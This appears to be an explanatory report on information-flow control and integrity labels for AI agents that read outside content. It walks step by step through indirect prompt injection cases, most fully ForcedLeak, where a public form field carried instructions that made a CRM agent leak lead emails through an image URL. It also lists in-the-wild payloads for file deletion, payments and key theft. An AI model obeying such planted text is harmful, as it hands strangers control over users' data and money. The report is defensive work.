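# Clean and Dirty Data as a Threat Model for AI Agents That Read Outside Content

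## What clean and dirty data mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools to read data and take actions for a user. Much of what it reads comes from people the user has never met, through email, web pages, support tickets and shared folders. Clean data is data that only parties trusted for the task could have written or changed. Dirty data is data that an outsider could have written or influenced, whether or not anyone meant harm. Sorting an agent's inputs this way gives its builders a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they can touch and what needs protecting. The builders can then ask which of the agent's actions dirty data can influence.

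### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text, so an AI agent also needs a program that runs tools for the model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how this program works. At each turn, it sends the model the conversation so far and a description of the available tools. The model replies with either ordinary text or a request to call a tool with particular arguments. The program decides whether to carry out the call. If it does, it appends the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer.

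Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. On the first turn, the model receives the developer's standing instructions (the "system message") and the user's request, and it calls an email search tool. On the second turn, it receives all of that again plus the emails. So when it writes the message to the manager, its input contains text by everyone who wrote to the user about the project, and possibly by people who only pretended to be writing about it.

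A model's context is all the text it receives at one step. The program marks each message with a role (system, user, assistant or tool) but then joins the messages into a single string. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with ordinary software, which has separate interfaces for different kinds of input. An agent's inputs share one memory, with textual separators between them, and the model processes them as one sequence. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe the user's request and an attacker's text as the same kind of tokens, the word fragments that a model takes in.

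Older software had a version of this problem. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a search box, and the database runs them because the program pasted the typed text into its own command. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, recall that programmers solved this by fixing the structure of the command before adding the user's text, so that the database could no longer parse that text as a command. This solution depends on SQL's grammar. English has no grammar that separates orders from information, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. Narisetty and colleagues conclude that any reliable separation has to come from outside the model. The analogy alone would not support that conclusion, but they also cite measurements by other researchers, who found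 that neither prompting nor further training reliably produced the separation in the models they tested.

### Indirect prompt injection

The developer Simon Willison named prompt injection in 2022, by analogy with SQL injection. At that stage the attacker was usually the user, who would tell a chatbot to ignore its instructions. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for an attack that someone else places in content the system reads, so that it does something its user did not intend.

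In one demonstration, Greshake and colleagues used Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser. Instructions on that page affected the model even when the user couldn't see them. They also described how an attacker can deliver instructions by leaving text on a public page for a search to retrieve, or by sending it directly, for instance in an email to an assistant that processes the inbox. Neither route requires access to the victim's computer or account. By 2025 the email route had worked on Microsoft Copilot. The UT Austin slides cite EchoLeak, a vulnerability through which a single email caused Copilot to leak files.

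*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) has a notation for the best-known form of the attack. *I* is the instructions, *D_T* is the data that a tool or the agent generates, *D_U* is the untrusted data, and *D_A* is the attacker's text. The double bar means one text sits inside another.

$$LLM(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx LLM(I \| D_A, (D_T, D_U))$$

The left side shows the attacker adding text to untrusted data, and the right side shows the effect, which is that the model behaves roughly as if that text were among its instructions.

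An attack does not have to look like an instruction, though. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) distinguishes between an agent mistaking data for a command and data swaying the agent's judgment. If a user asks an agent to choose a hotel, the agent has to read what hotels and guests have written, and a page of invented praise can change its choice without containing any commands. This is a good reason to define dirty data by who wrote it, since a definition based on commands would leave out the hotel page.

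### Who could have written it

An item in the context is dirty if someone outside the group trusted for the task could have written or changed it, even if no one did. wal.sh's *Tainted Data in LLM Pipelines*, a page on a personal website, applies the same rule to a web server's access log, calling anything a third party could have written "tainted". The server records every address that visitors request. A stranger can't open the company's log file but can still add a sentence to it by requesting an address that contains the sentence, which has no effect until an agent reads the log.

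Dirty data is often true and shared in good faith. A public weather forecast is dirty for most companies' agents, though it is probably also the best information available. Clean data can be wrong, as when an employee mistypes a figure in a price list that only staff can edit. Data can also be dirty when no attacker is involved. The UT Austin slides describe an untrusted source as one that an attacker "or accident" controls, and their examples include stale files.

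Whether data is true is separate from whether it influences an agent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. They also observe that the same retrieved passage is "evidence" to people who study citations, "context" to people who build retrieval systems and a "taint source" to security researchers. Calling the passage dirty addresses only the security researchers' concern.

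Whether data is clean depends on who could have written it, regardless of its formatting. A stranger's record is dirty even if it is neatly structured, and a colleague's garbled note is clean if only colleagues could have written it. The everyday phrase "data cleaning" is therefore misleading here. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025) describes how developers prepare training data with text cleaning, quality filters and safety filters. These steps improve or discard text based on its content, but they don't change who wrote it, so a stranger's email is still dirty after its spelling is corrected.

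The same work is mainly about data poisoning, in which an attacker changes the model itself by manipulating the data it learns from. Dirty data, as this report uses the term, reaches a trained model while it is working and does not change it, although a copy of the text may remain in the agent's files or memory. The two can overlap when an attacker's web page ends up in a training set, but researchers generally treat poisoned training data as a separate route of attack. *CommandSans* (2025), which proposes a defence against indirect prompt injection, leaves it out of scope.

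"Clean" and "dirty" are informal words. Paterson's essay *"Disregard that!" attacks*, published on a personal site, describes a context window compromised by "dirty untrusted input", which is about as close to a standard usage as exists. Research papers mostly use "trusted" and "untrusted", "high-integrity" and "low-integrity", or "untainted" and "tainted". An integrity label marks a piece of data as one or the other.

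Some researchers use "clean" differently. *ObliInjection* (2025), a study of attacks on systems that combine text from several sources, calls a segment clean if it contains no injected text and contaminated if it does. An honest product review is clean by that definition, but when data is classified by authorship, every review is dirty because any customer could have written it. The *ObliInjection* definition suits experiments, where the researcher planted the attack and knows where it is. A defender doesn't know that, but can usually find out who is able to post reviews before the agent reads any.

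### What the attacker can and cannot do

Most work in this area starts from similar assumptions, which Narisetty and colleagues call standard. Costa and colleagues, whose system FIDES enforces integrity labels, trust the user's messages and the agent's configuration (the model, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions). They assume an attacker who can tamper with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources and can observe the effects of some tool calls. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) also treats the prompt as trusted and external data as untrusted.

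Narisetty and colleagues otherwise assume a fairly strong attacker, who knows how the system works, including its defences, and can refine the text over repeated attempts. The attacker cannot alter the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or the software that checks its actions.

Researchers disagree about which data to treat as untrusted. Narisetty and colleagues include every tool result, along with stored memory and the output of other agents. Costa and colleagues allow that a search of a corporate database can return trusted data, while a search of the public web does not. The stricter rule is simpler to apply, but it leaves an agent with almost no clean facts to act on beyond the user's own words.

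Trusted data is also less reliable than the assumptions suggest. Greshake and colleagues describe an exploit in which a user copies a snippet from an attacker's website and pastes it into the chat, so the attacker's words arrive in the user's message. Tool descriptions are only as reliable as whoever supplies the tool. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists compromised tools among the main ways to attack an agent. An agent can also do damage without an attacker. Costa and colleagues note that models misread users and make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data is trusted.

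### Integrity and confidentiality

Clean and dirty describe the integrity of data, which concerns who could have written or influenced it. Confidentiality, which concerns who may read the data, is a separate property, but the two are easy to confuse because many attacks involve both.

An attack on integrity can happen in the setting used in the DataFilter work, where an employer has a model assess job candidates from their CVs. A candidate adds white text on a white background telling the model to recommend them. If the model obeys, the employer gets a corrupted recommendation, even though nothing secret has leaked.

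In July, Willison (2026) reported an attack on Anthropic's Claude that breached confidentiality by revealing a user's name, home city and employer to someone with no right to read them. Anthropic fixed the vulnerability by stopping Claude's web-fetching tool from following links it found in pages it had fetched.

A confidentiality label records who may read a piece of data, and it is independent of the integrity label. A job application is dirty and confidential because an outsider wrote it and it contains personal details. A company's published price list is clean and public.

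Researchers have paid far more attention to integrity. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang, Li and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 30 covered attacks on integrity, four on confidentiality and two on availability, meaning whether the system works at all. These counts are weak evidence of how often each harm occurs. Wang, Li and colleagues add that attacks on confidentiality increasingly work by hijacking the agent, so a leak often begins as an integrity failure.

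### Where the idea comes from

The underlying ideas are about fifty years old. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) describes mathematically how information may move between security classes. The classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a single lowest class that sits at or above both, so when a program combines data from two classes, the ordering determines the class of the result. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) presents Denning's axioms as a theoretical foundation for the access-control models it surveys.

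Most of the clean-and-dirty threat model already appears in Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force. Earlier work on secure computer systems was mostly about secrecy, but Biba asked how to protect good data from improper modification. Narisetty and colleagues draw two rules from his model. A program that reads data below its own integrity level drops to that level, and a program may not write to anything above its level. Under these rules, once an agent's model has read untrusted text, it may no longer authorise an action that requires high integrity.

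The programming language Perl put a related idea into everyday use with its "taint mode", which stops a program from accidentally using data from outside itself to affect something else outside itself. A guide from the Linux Documentation Project explains that Perl marks all external input as tainted, including command-line arguments. Perl contributed a working check at the point where data causes an effect. Its documentation strongly recommends taint mode for any program that runs on someone else's behalf, which describes an AI agent fairly well. The comparison is imperfect because a Perl program keeps its data in separate variables, so one can be tainted while another is not, whereas an agent's model takes in the whole context at once.

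### An accounts assistant

Consider an invented company that has an agent in its accounts department. A member of staff asks it to pay the invoices due this week and to email a summary to a manager. The agent's context begins with the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and this request. Its tools then let it read from four places:

- a mailbox of supplier emails, many with invoices attached
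- a supplier register, which only staff can edit, with each supplier's name, bank account and payment terms
- support tickets, some of them about disputed deliveries or bills
- the web, through a search tool and a tool that opens pages

The agent can also act. One tool makes a payment when the agent gives it an account number and an amount, and another emails any text to any address. Using a reading tool is also an action, since opening a web page sends a request to somebody else's server.

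On an ordinary day, the agent takes the amount and due date from an invoice in an email and looks up the bank account in the register. It reads in a ticket that half the delivery arrived broken, so it reduces the payment. Because the supplier bills in euros, it also checks the exchange rate on the web. The payment now depends on text from all four places. The register determines which account receives the money, and the other three determine how much.

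## Deciding which sources are clean

Somebody has to decide which of the accounts assistant's four sources to trust before any rule about its payments can work. By definition, whether a source is clean depends on who can write to it. Companies often go by where the data is kept instead, trusting what is on their own systems and distrusting what arrives from outside out of habit, and this sometimes gives the opposite answer.

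### Storage and authorship

In an example from Costa and colleagues, a corporate database returns trusted data and the public web does not. This works as an illustration, but a company that made it a rule would be using the storage test.

A corporate database is clean only if every route into it begins with a trusted person. Staff may type in some records, but many databases also take them from a form on the company's website, a mailbox that turns emails into tickets, or another company's app with permission to add records. Records that arrive through a route open to outsiders are dirty, however well the company guards the database against break-ins.

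The rule that public sources are dirty also has exceptions. Only a central bank's staff can change its exchange-rate page. A company that trusts the bank's rates can treat that page as clean for this one purpose, provided the agent goes directly to the bank's address over a connection that verifies the site's identity. A search result quoting the same rate is still dirty, because anyone can publish a page that claims to quote the bank.

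| | Only trusted parties can write | Outsiders can write |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the company** | Supplier register | Support tickets, web form submissions |
| **Outside the company** | Central bank's page of exchange rates | Search results, customer reviews |

The tests give different answers in the top right and bottom left cells. If a company wrongly treats the central bank's page as dirty, its agent asks for approval more often than it needs to. Wrongly treating web form submissions as clean is much more serious, because it gives strangers influence over whatever the agent can do.

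### ForcedLeak

In 2025, Noma, a company that sells security for AI agents, found a vulnerability of the more dangerous kind and named it ForcedLeak. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it affected customers of Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents, who had also switched on a feature called Web-to-Lead. This feature puts a form on a public web page for leads (possible customers), such as people at a conference, and saves what they type in the company's customer relationship management (CRM) database.

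*ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025), a forum repost of Noma's full report, explains how Noma's researchers prepared the attack. They first asked the agent what colour red and yellow make. It answered "orange", and they concluded that it was not confined to questions about sales. They then checked the length limits of the form's fields. The name, company and email fields allowed between 40 and 80 characters each, too few for a set of instructions, but the description field allowed 42,000.

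The attack then ran as follows:

1. The attacker fills in the public form and types four numbered requests into the description field.
2. Salesforce saves the submission as a lead in the CRM.
3. An employee asks the agent to check that lead, answer the person's questions and draft a reply.
4. The agent fetches the record, so its context now contains the employee's request and the attacker's text. The model acts on both.
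5. Following the attacker's text, the agent looks up the email addresses of the company's other leads. It then adds an image to its answer and writes those email addresses into the image's web address.
6. The employee's screen tries to load the image, which sends the email addresses to the attacker's server.

The last step should have failed, because Salesforce's pages had a content security policy, which lists the sites a browser may load images from. But one domain on the list had expired, and the researchers bought it for $5. A list of trusted sources can go wrong in the same way, because a source can change hands while its name stays the same. This is a reason to check from time to time who controls each entry.

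Noma's report describes the malicious instructions as embedded in "trusted data sources". By the storage test, the attacker's text became trusted at step 2, when it entered the CRM. It was still untrusted by the writer test, because a stranger had written it. The employee's request in step 3 was ordinary. A company could have labelled the description field dirty when it published the form, before any attack.

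Noma's report rates the severity of ForcedLeak at 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard scale for vulnerabilities. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* gives the initial rating as 9.1. Both scores estimate how much damage the flaw could do. Noma built a working demonstration, but its report identifies no company that lost data this way.

Noma reported the problem on 28 July 2025, Salesforce acknowledged it on 31 July, and Noma published its account on 25 September. Salesforce's main fix blocked the route by which data could leave. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reported that, from 8 September, agents could use only external addresses on a list that each customer's administrators control. Salesforce also took back the expired domain.

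Salesforce had made another change against prompt injection in August. Its *Security Advisories* describe the change without mentioning ForcedLeak. Agents now had to ask a person to confirm certain standard actions, including updating a customer's contact details, cancelling an order and resetting a password. Salesforce recommended that customers require the same for any sensitive actions they had built themselves.

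These rules classify destinations and actions but not sources, so a stranger's text can still reach the agent through the form. Protection then depends on how completely Salesforce and its customers have listed the harmful things an agent might do with that text. Noma also advised customers to search their existing leads for suspicious submissions, which is sensible after an incident but finds only the attacks that somebody recognises.

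### Labels for the accounts assistant

The owners of the hypothetical accounts assistant apply the writer test by going through everything that enters its context and asking who could have written any part of it.

| Source | Who can write to it | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's instructions | The company's developers | Clean | Outsiders have no way to edit them |
| Request from a member of staff | That member of staff | Clean | The agent is working for this person, though any text they paste in keeps its original author |
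| Tool descriptions | Whoever supplies each tool | Clean for tools the company built; dirty for others until someone reviews them | The text comes from the supplier |
| Supplier emails and invoices | Anyone who knows the mailbox's address | Dirty | A stranger can send an invoice |
| Supplier register | Staff | Clean | Only staff can edit it |
| Support tickets | Anyone who can open a ticket, plus staff who reply | Dirty | Staff replies sit beside outsiders' text |
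| Web search results and pages | Anyone who publishes a page or comments on one | Dirty | The company controls none of it |

The storage test would wrongly classify support tickets as clean. They seem internal because they sit in the company's own system and staff handle them all day, but they exist to let outsiders write to the company.

How far the register's clean label can be trusted depends on how the company adds entries. A new supplier's bank details probably arrive by email. If an employee phones the supplier on a known number, confirms the details and types them in, that is an endorsement, a deliberate decision to treat a dirty item as clean after a check. If the employee copies the details straight from the email, the register looks just as clean but contains whatever the sender wanted. The label would also have to change if the company let the agent edit the register, since anyone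 who could steer the agent by email could then change the register too.

Researchers can avoid much of this work in experiments. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. AgentDojo has no integrity labels, so they added their own, labelling a field untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. If any attack used the body of an email, for example, the bodies of all emails counted as untrusted. They also considered asking which data an outsider could really alter, but chose this rule because it gave a clearer baseline.

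Under that rule, no attack in the benchmark can arrive through a field labelled trusted. The results are good evidence of what FIDES does with correct labels, but they don't show whether a company would label its data correctly. A customer that had labelled its whole CRM trusted would have let ForcedLeak through even with FIDES.

Labelling everything dirty to be safe can block legitimate actions. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file lowered the integrity of the context, and FIDES then blocked actions such as scheduling a payment. Blocking them is right if a stranger could have written the file, but if the user wrote it, the label is wrong and the user loses a useful feature.

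### Forwarded emails, shared documents and stolen accounts

Suppose a colleague forwards a supplier's complaint with the note "please deal with this". A rule based only on the sender's account would label the whole message clean, even though the supplier wrote everything except the note. Forwarding the complaint doesn't mean endorsing it, since people often forward an email so that somebody else will read it properly. Software can't reliably find where the colleague's words end, because email programs mark forwarded text only by convention and a sender can imitate the marks. It is safer to label the whole message dirty, and the colleague can ask the agent directly if they want it to act.

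The label on a shared document has to cover everyone who has ever been able to edit it, unless its version history shows who wrote each part. If an outside consultant could edit a planning document until last month, text the consultant wrote may still be there. A document that anyone with the link can edit is dirty from the moment the link exists, even if its owner has shared the link only with colleagues.

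The writer test can't detect a compromised staff account. An attacker with an employee's password can edit the supplier register, and the software will record the employee as the author. In practice, a clean label means that the company's login system attributed the data to a trusted person. If the company kept a record of who wrote what and when, it can repair the labels afterwards by treating everything written from the account after the break-in as dirty until someone has checked it.

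Connected apps need the same treatment, because any app with write permission counts as a writer. In late August 2025, after a security incident, Salesforce cut off Salesloft's Drift app. A day later, it announced that it had disabled all integrations with Salesloft's technologies as a precaution. A company that had labeled such an app a trusted writer would have had to change that label that day.

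### Software packages and tool descriptions

An agent that writes software often installs packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published. A package usually has a named publisher, but its contents can come from anyone who can release a new version and from anyone who writes the other packages it depends on. All of these people can supply documentation that the agent reads and code that it runs. A company can review a particular version and record its digital fingerprint, which endorses only that version.

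Even a package from an honest author may be unsafe. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in Markdownify, which converts web pages into a simple text format. The program checked only that it had received an address, so an attacker could get an agent to request pages meant to be reachable only from inside the server's own network. A contributor added a filter, but a user pointed out that it had inherited the weaknesses of the project it came from. Markdownify could pass the writer test and still have this flaw, because the test concerns who wrote the code, not how well they wrote it.

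Markdownify is a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting language models to tools. When an agent connects to an MCP server, the server sends each tool's name, description and input format. These go into the model's context, but the tool's code does not. The supplier of a tool can therefore write directly into the context before the agent has fetched anything.

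Shi and colleagues trust tool providers and servers, much as Costa and colleagues trust tool descriptions. That assumption is reasonable in research on other routes of attack, but a company that installs a stranger's tool can't safely make it. Shi and colleagues' own defence shows how much a description can influence a model. They add security advice to the descriptions and have the model review its planned calls. With both measures, only 0.13% of attacks succeeded in a test with 792 malicious prompts. The review step accounts for some of that result, but the defence also relies on models following descriptions, and a hostile supplier could exploit that.

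Tool descriptions are at least short enough to review. Shi and colleagues collected 1,856 tools from 100 MCP servers and found that the average description had about 55 tokens, plus about 100 more describing the inputs. At that length, an agent with twenty tools has about 3,000 tokens of descriptions, which a person can read in 15 minutes. About 65% of the descriptions stated only the tool's basic function, so an instruction to the model would often stand out.

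The review covers only the text the reviewer saw. A server sends its tool descriptions again when an agent connects, and some servers generate them while running (Shi and colleagues left those out of their collection). The company can keep a copy of the approved text and refuse a tool whose description no longer matches it.

A clean description also doesn't mean that the data the tool returns is clean. Even if the company's own developers wrote the description of the accounts assistant's web search tool, the search results are still dirty. Each tool's results need their own label, because a single label for the whole server is not enough. Shi and colleagues found tools for web access, database access, file access and running commands in many kinds of server, so a server sold as office software may include a tool that opens web pages.

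### Labels with more than two levels

With only two labels, an invoice from a supplier of ten years' standing and an invoice from a complete stranger are both simply dirty. A company may well want to treat them differently. Costa and colleagues describe a finer scheme, in which the integrity label of an item is the set of people who could have written it. When the agent combines two items, the result gets the union of their sets. If $W(x)$ is the set of possible writers of item $x$, and $xy$ is something made from both $x$ and $y$, then

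$$W(xy) = W(x) \cup W(y)$$

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla can edit one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev can edit another. A summary of both could contain words written by any of the four. Confidentiality depends instead on the intersection of the two groups. If these groups were the permitted readers of each document, only Ben and Carla would be allowed to read the summary.

The two-level scheme is a special case of this one. Let $T$ be the set of people trusted for a particular task. An item is clean for that task when

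$$W(x) \subseteq T$$

and dirty otherwise. The advantage of storing $W(x)$ is that $T$ can change with the task. If an employee asks the accounts assistant to summarize a discussion among colleagues, $T$ might include the whole staff. For a change to a supplier's bank details it might include only two people in finance. A document that anyone on the staff can edit is clean for the summary and dirty for the bank details, and nobody has to relabel it in between.

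Labelling data with sets of individuals becomes unwieldy in a large company, and many outside authors are unknown, so labelling by organisation is a compromise. The accounts assistant could use one label for the company's finance staff, one for each known supplier and one for the general public. The company could then let a supplier's invoice influence the amount it pays that supplier, up to the value of the order, but not let a stranger's email influence any payment.

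Labeling each decision with the set of sources whose text went into it lets a company stop an email from one supplier from affecting what it pays another. If text from both suppliers has gone into a decision, the label contains both names, and the company's rule can require that it contain only one. Ranking the sources, with staff at the top, known suppliers in the middle and the public at the bottom, might seem simpler, but it can't support this rule because it puts all suppliers on the same level.

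Finer labels need better evidence of who wrote what. Anyone with an email program can send a message that appears to come from a supplier. Costa and colleagues point out that mail servers can authenticate sender addresses using DMARC, a standard that lets a domain's owner tell other mail servers how to handle messages that fail a check of their origin. This check narrows the possible writers to people who can send from the supplier's domain, including anyone who has broken into an account there.

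In FIDES, a small piece of software around each tool labels the data when the tool reads it. It can give the whole result one label or label each part separately, which matters for a record that mixes text from staff and outsiders. Labelling data when it is read also suits sources whose writers change. If the company lets a consultant edit a document from Tuesday, the label on a copy read on Wednesday can include the consultant, provided the software checks the permissions each time.

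### How much outside content is hostile

A source can be called dirty whether many or few of its authors mean harm. In April 2026, Google reported an attempt to find out how many do on the public web. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots each contain two to three billion pages. They first looked for familiar phrases such as "if you are an AI", then had Google's Gemini model judge the purpose of each suspicious passage, and finally checked the results by hand. The later stages were necessary because most of the passages the phrase search found were harmless, many of them in articles about prompt injection.

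Much of what remained was fairly mild. Some site owners had hidden jokes for AI assistants, such as an instruction to "tweet like a bird" (Help Net Security, *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*). Others wanted summaries of their pages to include extra context, tried to get assistants to recommend their business, or told AI systems to stay away. Google found a few attempts to steal data and several sites with commands to delete the files on a user's machine. It judged most of these to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and saw little sign of the more advanced techniques that researchers had published.

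Between November 2025 and February 2026, the number of detections in Google's malicious category rose by 32%. Google published no absolute counts, so the rise could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 100,000 to 132,000, and readers can't calculate what share of the web is hostile. Google also did not say whether it had adjusted for the size of the snapshots. A snapshot of three billion pages is 50% larger than one of two billion, so a change in size could account for some of the rise or could have hidden a larger one. The search would have missed unusual wording, and the archive leaves out most social media.

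The security company Forcepoint published its own findings in the same week, in Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. The report counts exactly ten sites but doesn't give the number of pages searched, so there is no total to compare the count with. Nine of the sites hid the injected text from visitors. Four put it in comments in the page's code, four used styling to hide it, and one put it in the page's metadata. The tenth showed visitors a command to delete files.

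Five of the ten payloads aimed at something beyond the wording of the agent's answer:

- sending the attacker a secret key
- opening a site's administration page
- deleting what looks like a backup folder
- paying $5,000 through PayPal
- making a donation through a payment link

The other five were meant to change or block the answer. One was an instruction to write a poem about corn, and another was an instruction to insert the word "cows" repeatedly. Sewani treats all ten as attacks and suspects that several sites share a toolkit. Google's reading seems more likely for at least some of them. The payload with the request for the secret key also includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag", which is what contestants hunt for in hacking competitions. The PayPal payload is harder to explain that way, since it includes a link, an amount and the buttons to press. Neither report documents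 an agent that obeyed any of this text.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, is more alarmed and says attackers are actively using the method. It counted 22 distinct techniques in its own detections, and its cases include the first page it had seen that was written to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements. A count of techniques shows how varied the attacks are but not how common they are, so it adds nothing to what Google reported about frequency.

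The evidence suggests that most dirty web content is harmless, so any restriction on dirty data will probably fall mainly on innocent pages. That estimate doesn't apply to the accounts assistant's mailbox, because somebody who wants money from a particular company can send it an invoice instead of hiding text on a web page and waiting for a suitable agent to visit. Scans of the public web also miss attacks like ForcedLeak, because what a visitor types into a form goes into a private database that Common Crawl doesn't cover.

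## How dirty content spreads within one session

The accounts assistant combines an invoice, a register entry and a support ticket into a new document, such as a payment request or a summary. Its owners have labelled the sources but not the new document, so the software around the assistant needs a rule for working out that document's label.

### Joining labels

The usual rule is that an output takes the combined label of everything that went into it, so one dirty input makes the output dirty. Costa and colleagues write this with a two-label version of Denning's lattice. The labels have an order,

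$$\text{clean} \sqsubseteq \text{dirty}$$

which means that clean data may go wherever dirty data may go, but not the other way round. The join of two labels, written $\sqcup$, is the lowest label that is at or above both:

$$\text{clean} \sqcup \text{clean} = \text{clean} \qquad \text{clean} \sqcup \text{dirty} = \text{dirty} \qquad \text{dirty} \sqcup \text{dirty} = \text{dirty}$$

If a model receives inputs $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ and $L(x)$ is the label of $x$, then

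$$L(\text{output}) = L(x_1) \sqcup L(x_2) \sqcup \cdots \sqcup L(x_n)$$

The amount of dirty text makes no difference. One line from a stranger in a hundred pages written by staff has the same effect as a hundred pages written by strangers.

For confidentiality labels, the join is the intersection of the sets of permitted readers, so the audience never grows as the agent adds documents. Suppose 15 people may read a supplier's contract, 6 may read a salary file, and 4 may read both. Only those 4 may read a summary of the two documents. If the agent then adds a ticket that 9 people may read, including only one of the 4, the audience shrinks to that person. Under Costa and colleagues' confidentiality rule, a tool may send text only if every recipient is a permitted reader. The agent could therefore email the first summary to a manager among the 4, but could email the second only if the manager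 is the one remaining reader. Adding a public document would leave the audience unchanged, since everyone may read it.

### One email in the accounts assistant's context

In the simplest agent that Costa and colleagues describe, the software keeps a running label for the whole conversation and joins the label of each new message to it. The model's reply gets the combined label of everything the model received. The table shows how this works when the accounts assistant pays one invoice.

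| Step | What happens | Label of the new item | Label of the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer's instructions, tool descriptions and staff request arrive | Clean | Clean |
| 2 | The agent reads the payment terms in the supplier register | Clean | Clean |
| 3 | **The agent opens a supplier's email with an invoice for €1,840** | **Dirty** | **Dirty** |
| 4 | The agent looks up that supplier's bank account in the register | Dirty | Dirty |
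| 5 | The agent asks to pay €1,840 into that account | Dirty | Dirty |

The whole context becomes dirty at step 3, even if the email is a genuine invoice from a supplier the company has used for years. If the company allows payments only from a clean context, the software blocks the payment at step 5.

The result in step 4 is dirty even though only staff can edit the register and the stored entry is still clean. The label of a tool's result includes the label of the call that requested it, and the email may have influenced that call. For example, a supplier could write that it now trades under another company's name, and the agent would then look up that company. The entry would be accurate, but an outsider would have chosen which entry the agent read.

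The order of events also matters. If the employee's request had named the supplier and the amount, the agent could have paid after step 2 and then opened the mailbox. If it had opened the mailbox first, the payment would have been refused.

### Label creep

The context's label can rise during a session but never falls. Long sessions therefore tend to end up dirty, a problem known in security research as label creep. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) discuss it for language models in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*. A rough calculation shows how quickly it happens. If one tool result in ten is dirty and the results are independent, the chance that the context is still clean after $n$ results is

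$$0.9^n$$

or about 35% after 10 results and 12% after 20. An agent that mostly reads email will hardly get past its first step.

The software also refuses harmless work. One of Costa and colleagues' example tasks is to read the top three emails in a mailbox and send them to someone as a Slack message. The user has chosen the tools, the number of emails and the recipient, so none of these depends on the emails' content. But the simple agent requests the Slack message after reading the emails, and a rule that requires a clean context blocks it. One way to avoid this is to hide the emails from the model until the message is sent, which requires a different agent design.

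The problem is worse for the accounts assistant because it has several invoices to pay. Once it has read the first email, its context is dirty for all the remaining payments, including payments to suppliers who have sent nothing. Labels that name individual suppliers don't help much if the agent keeps everything in one context. If a rule says each payment may depend on only one supplier, every later payment is blocked once the agent has opened emails from two. A separate session for each invoice would fix that.

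A company could have the agent ask a person to approve its actions whenever the context is dirty. Costa and colleagues warn that such requests can lead to confirmation fatigue, in which people approve without reading. With label creep, the employee sees the same warning before nearly every payment, so the warning no longer helps them spot the payment that needs attention.

### Why program taint tracking transfers badly

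Taint tracking works better in ordinary programs because each operation has a known effect. Suppose a program adds a shipping charge to the amount on an invoice, then copies a bank account number from the register. A tracker can follow both values through memory and mark only the total as tainted, since the account number doesn't depend on the invoice.

If a language model does the same job, it writes a payment request containing both numbers, but any input token may have affected any output token. The account number probably came from the register, but nothing in how the model works guarantees that. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls tracking labels through language models an open problem and concludes that, for now, the output has to carry the labels of all the inputs.

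This assumption is safe but often wrong. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) examines applications in which ordinary code puts data into a prompt and then uses the model's output. It tests 353 pairs from 62 files, each made up of a slot in a prompt and an operation where tainted data could do damage. Data from the slot could reach the operation in 110 pairs, so assuming that everything spreads would raise a false alarm for the other 243, or 69%. That share may not apply to agents, which choose their own tools, but it shows how much precision the joining rule can lose.

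Trackers that compare text have a different problem, because a model can translate or paraphrase an email, and a search for the original wording then finds nothing. An email can also affect what an agent does without any of its content appearing in the action.

### Explicit and implicit flow

In an explicit flow, content from a source ends up in an action, whether the agent copies it or paraphrases it. When the accounts assistant reads €1,840 on an invoice and asks to pay €1,840, the amount flows explicitly from the email into the payment. The flow would still be explicit if the assistant told the manager that the supplier wanted "a little under two thousand euros".

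In an implicit flow, dirty content changes which action the agent takes, but none of its text appears in the action. Suppose the company pays for goods only after they arrive, and somebody opens a support ticket saying all forty boxes have arrived. The agent then pays the amount on the company's purchase order into the account listed in the register. The amount and the account number both come from clean sources, and nothing in the payment request comes from the ticket. But if the ticket is false, an outsider has caused the company to pay for boxes it never received.

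Implicit flow is easier to follow when the choice appears in written code. *SPA* (2026) describes a system in which an agent writes its plan as a program and a verifier checks the labels of each step. The verifier keeps an extra label, $pc$, for the conditions under which a step runs. ("Program counter" is the usual name for a computer's record of its place in a program.) When the plan branches on a condition $p$ with label $\lambda(p)$, the steps inside the branch get the label

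$$pc' = pc \sqcup \lambda(p)$$

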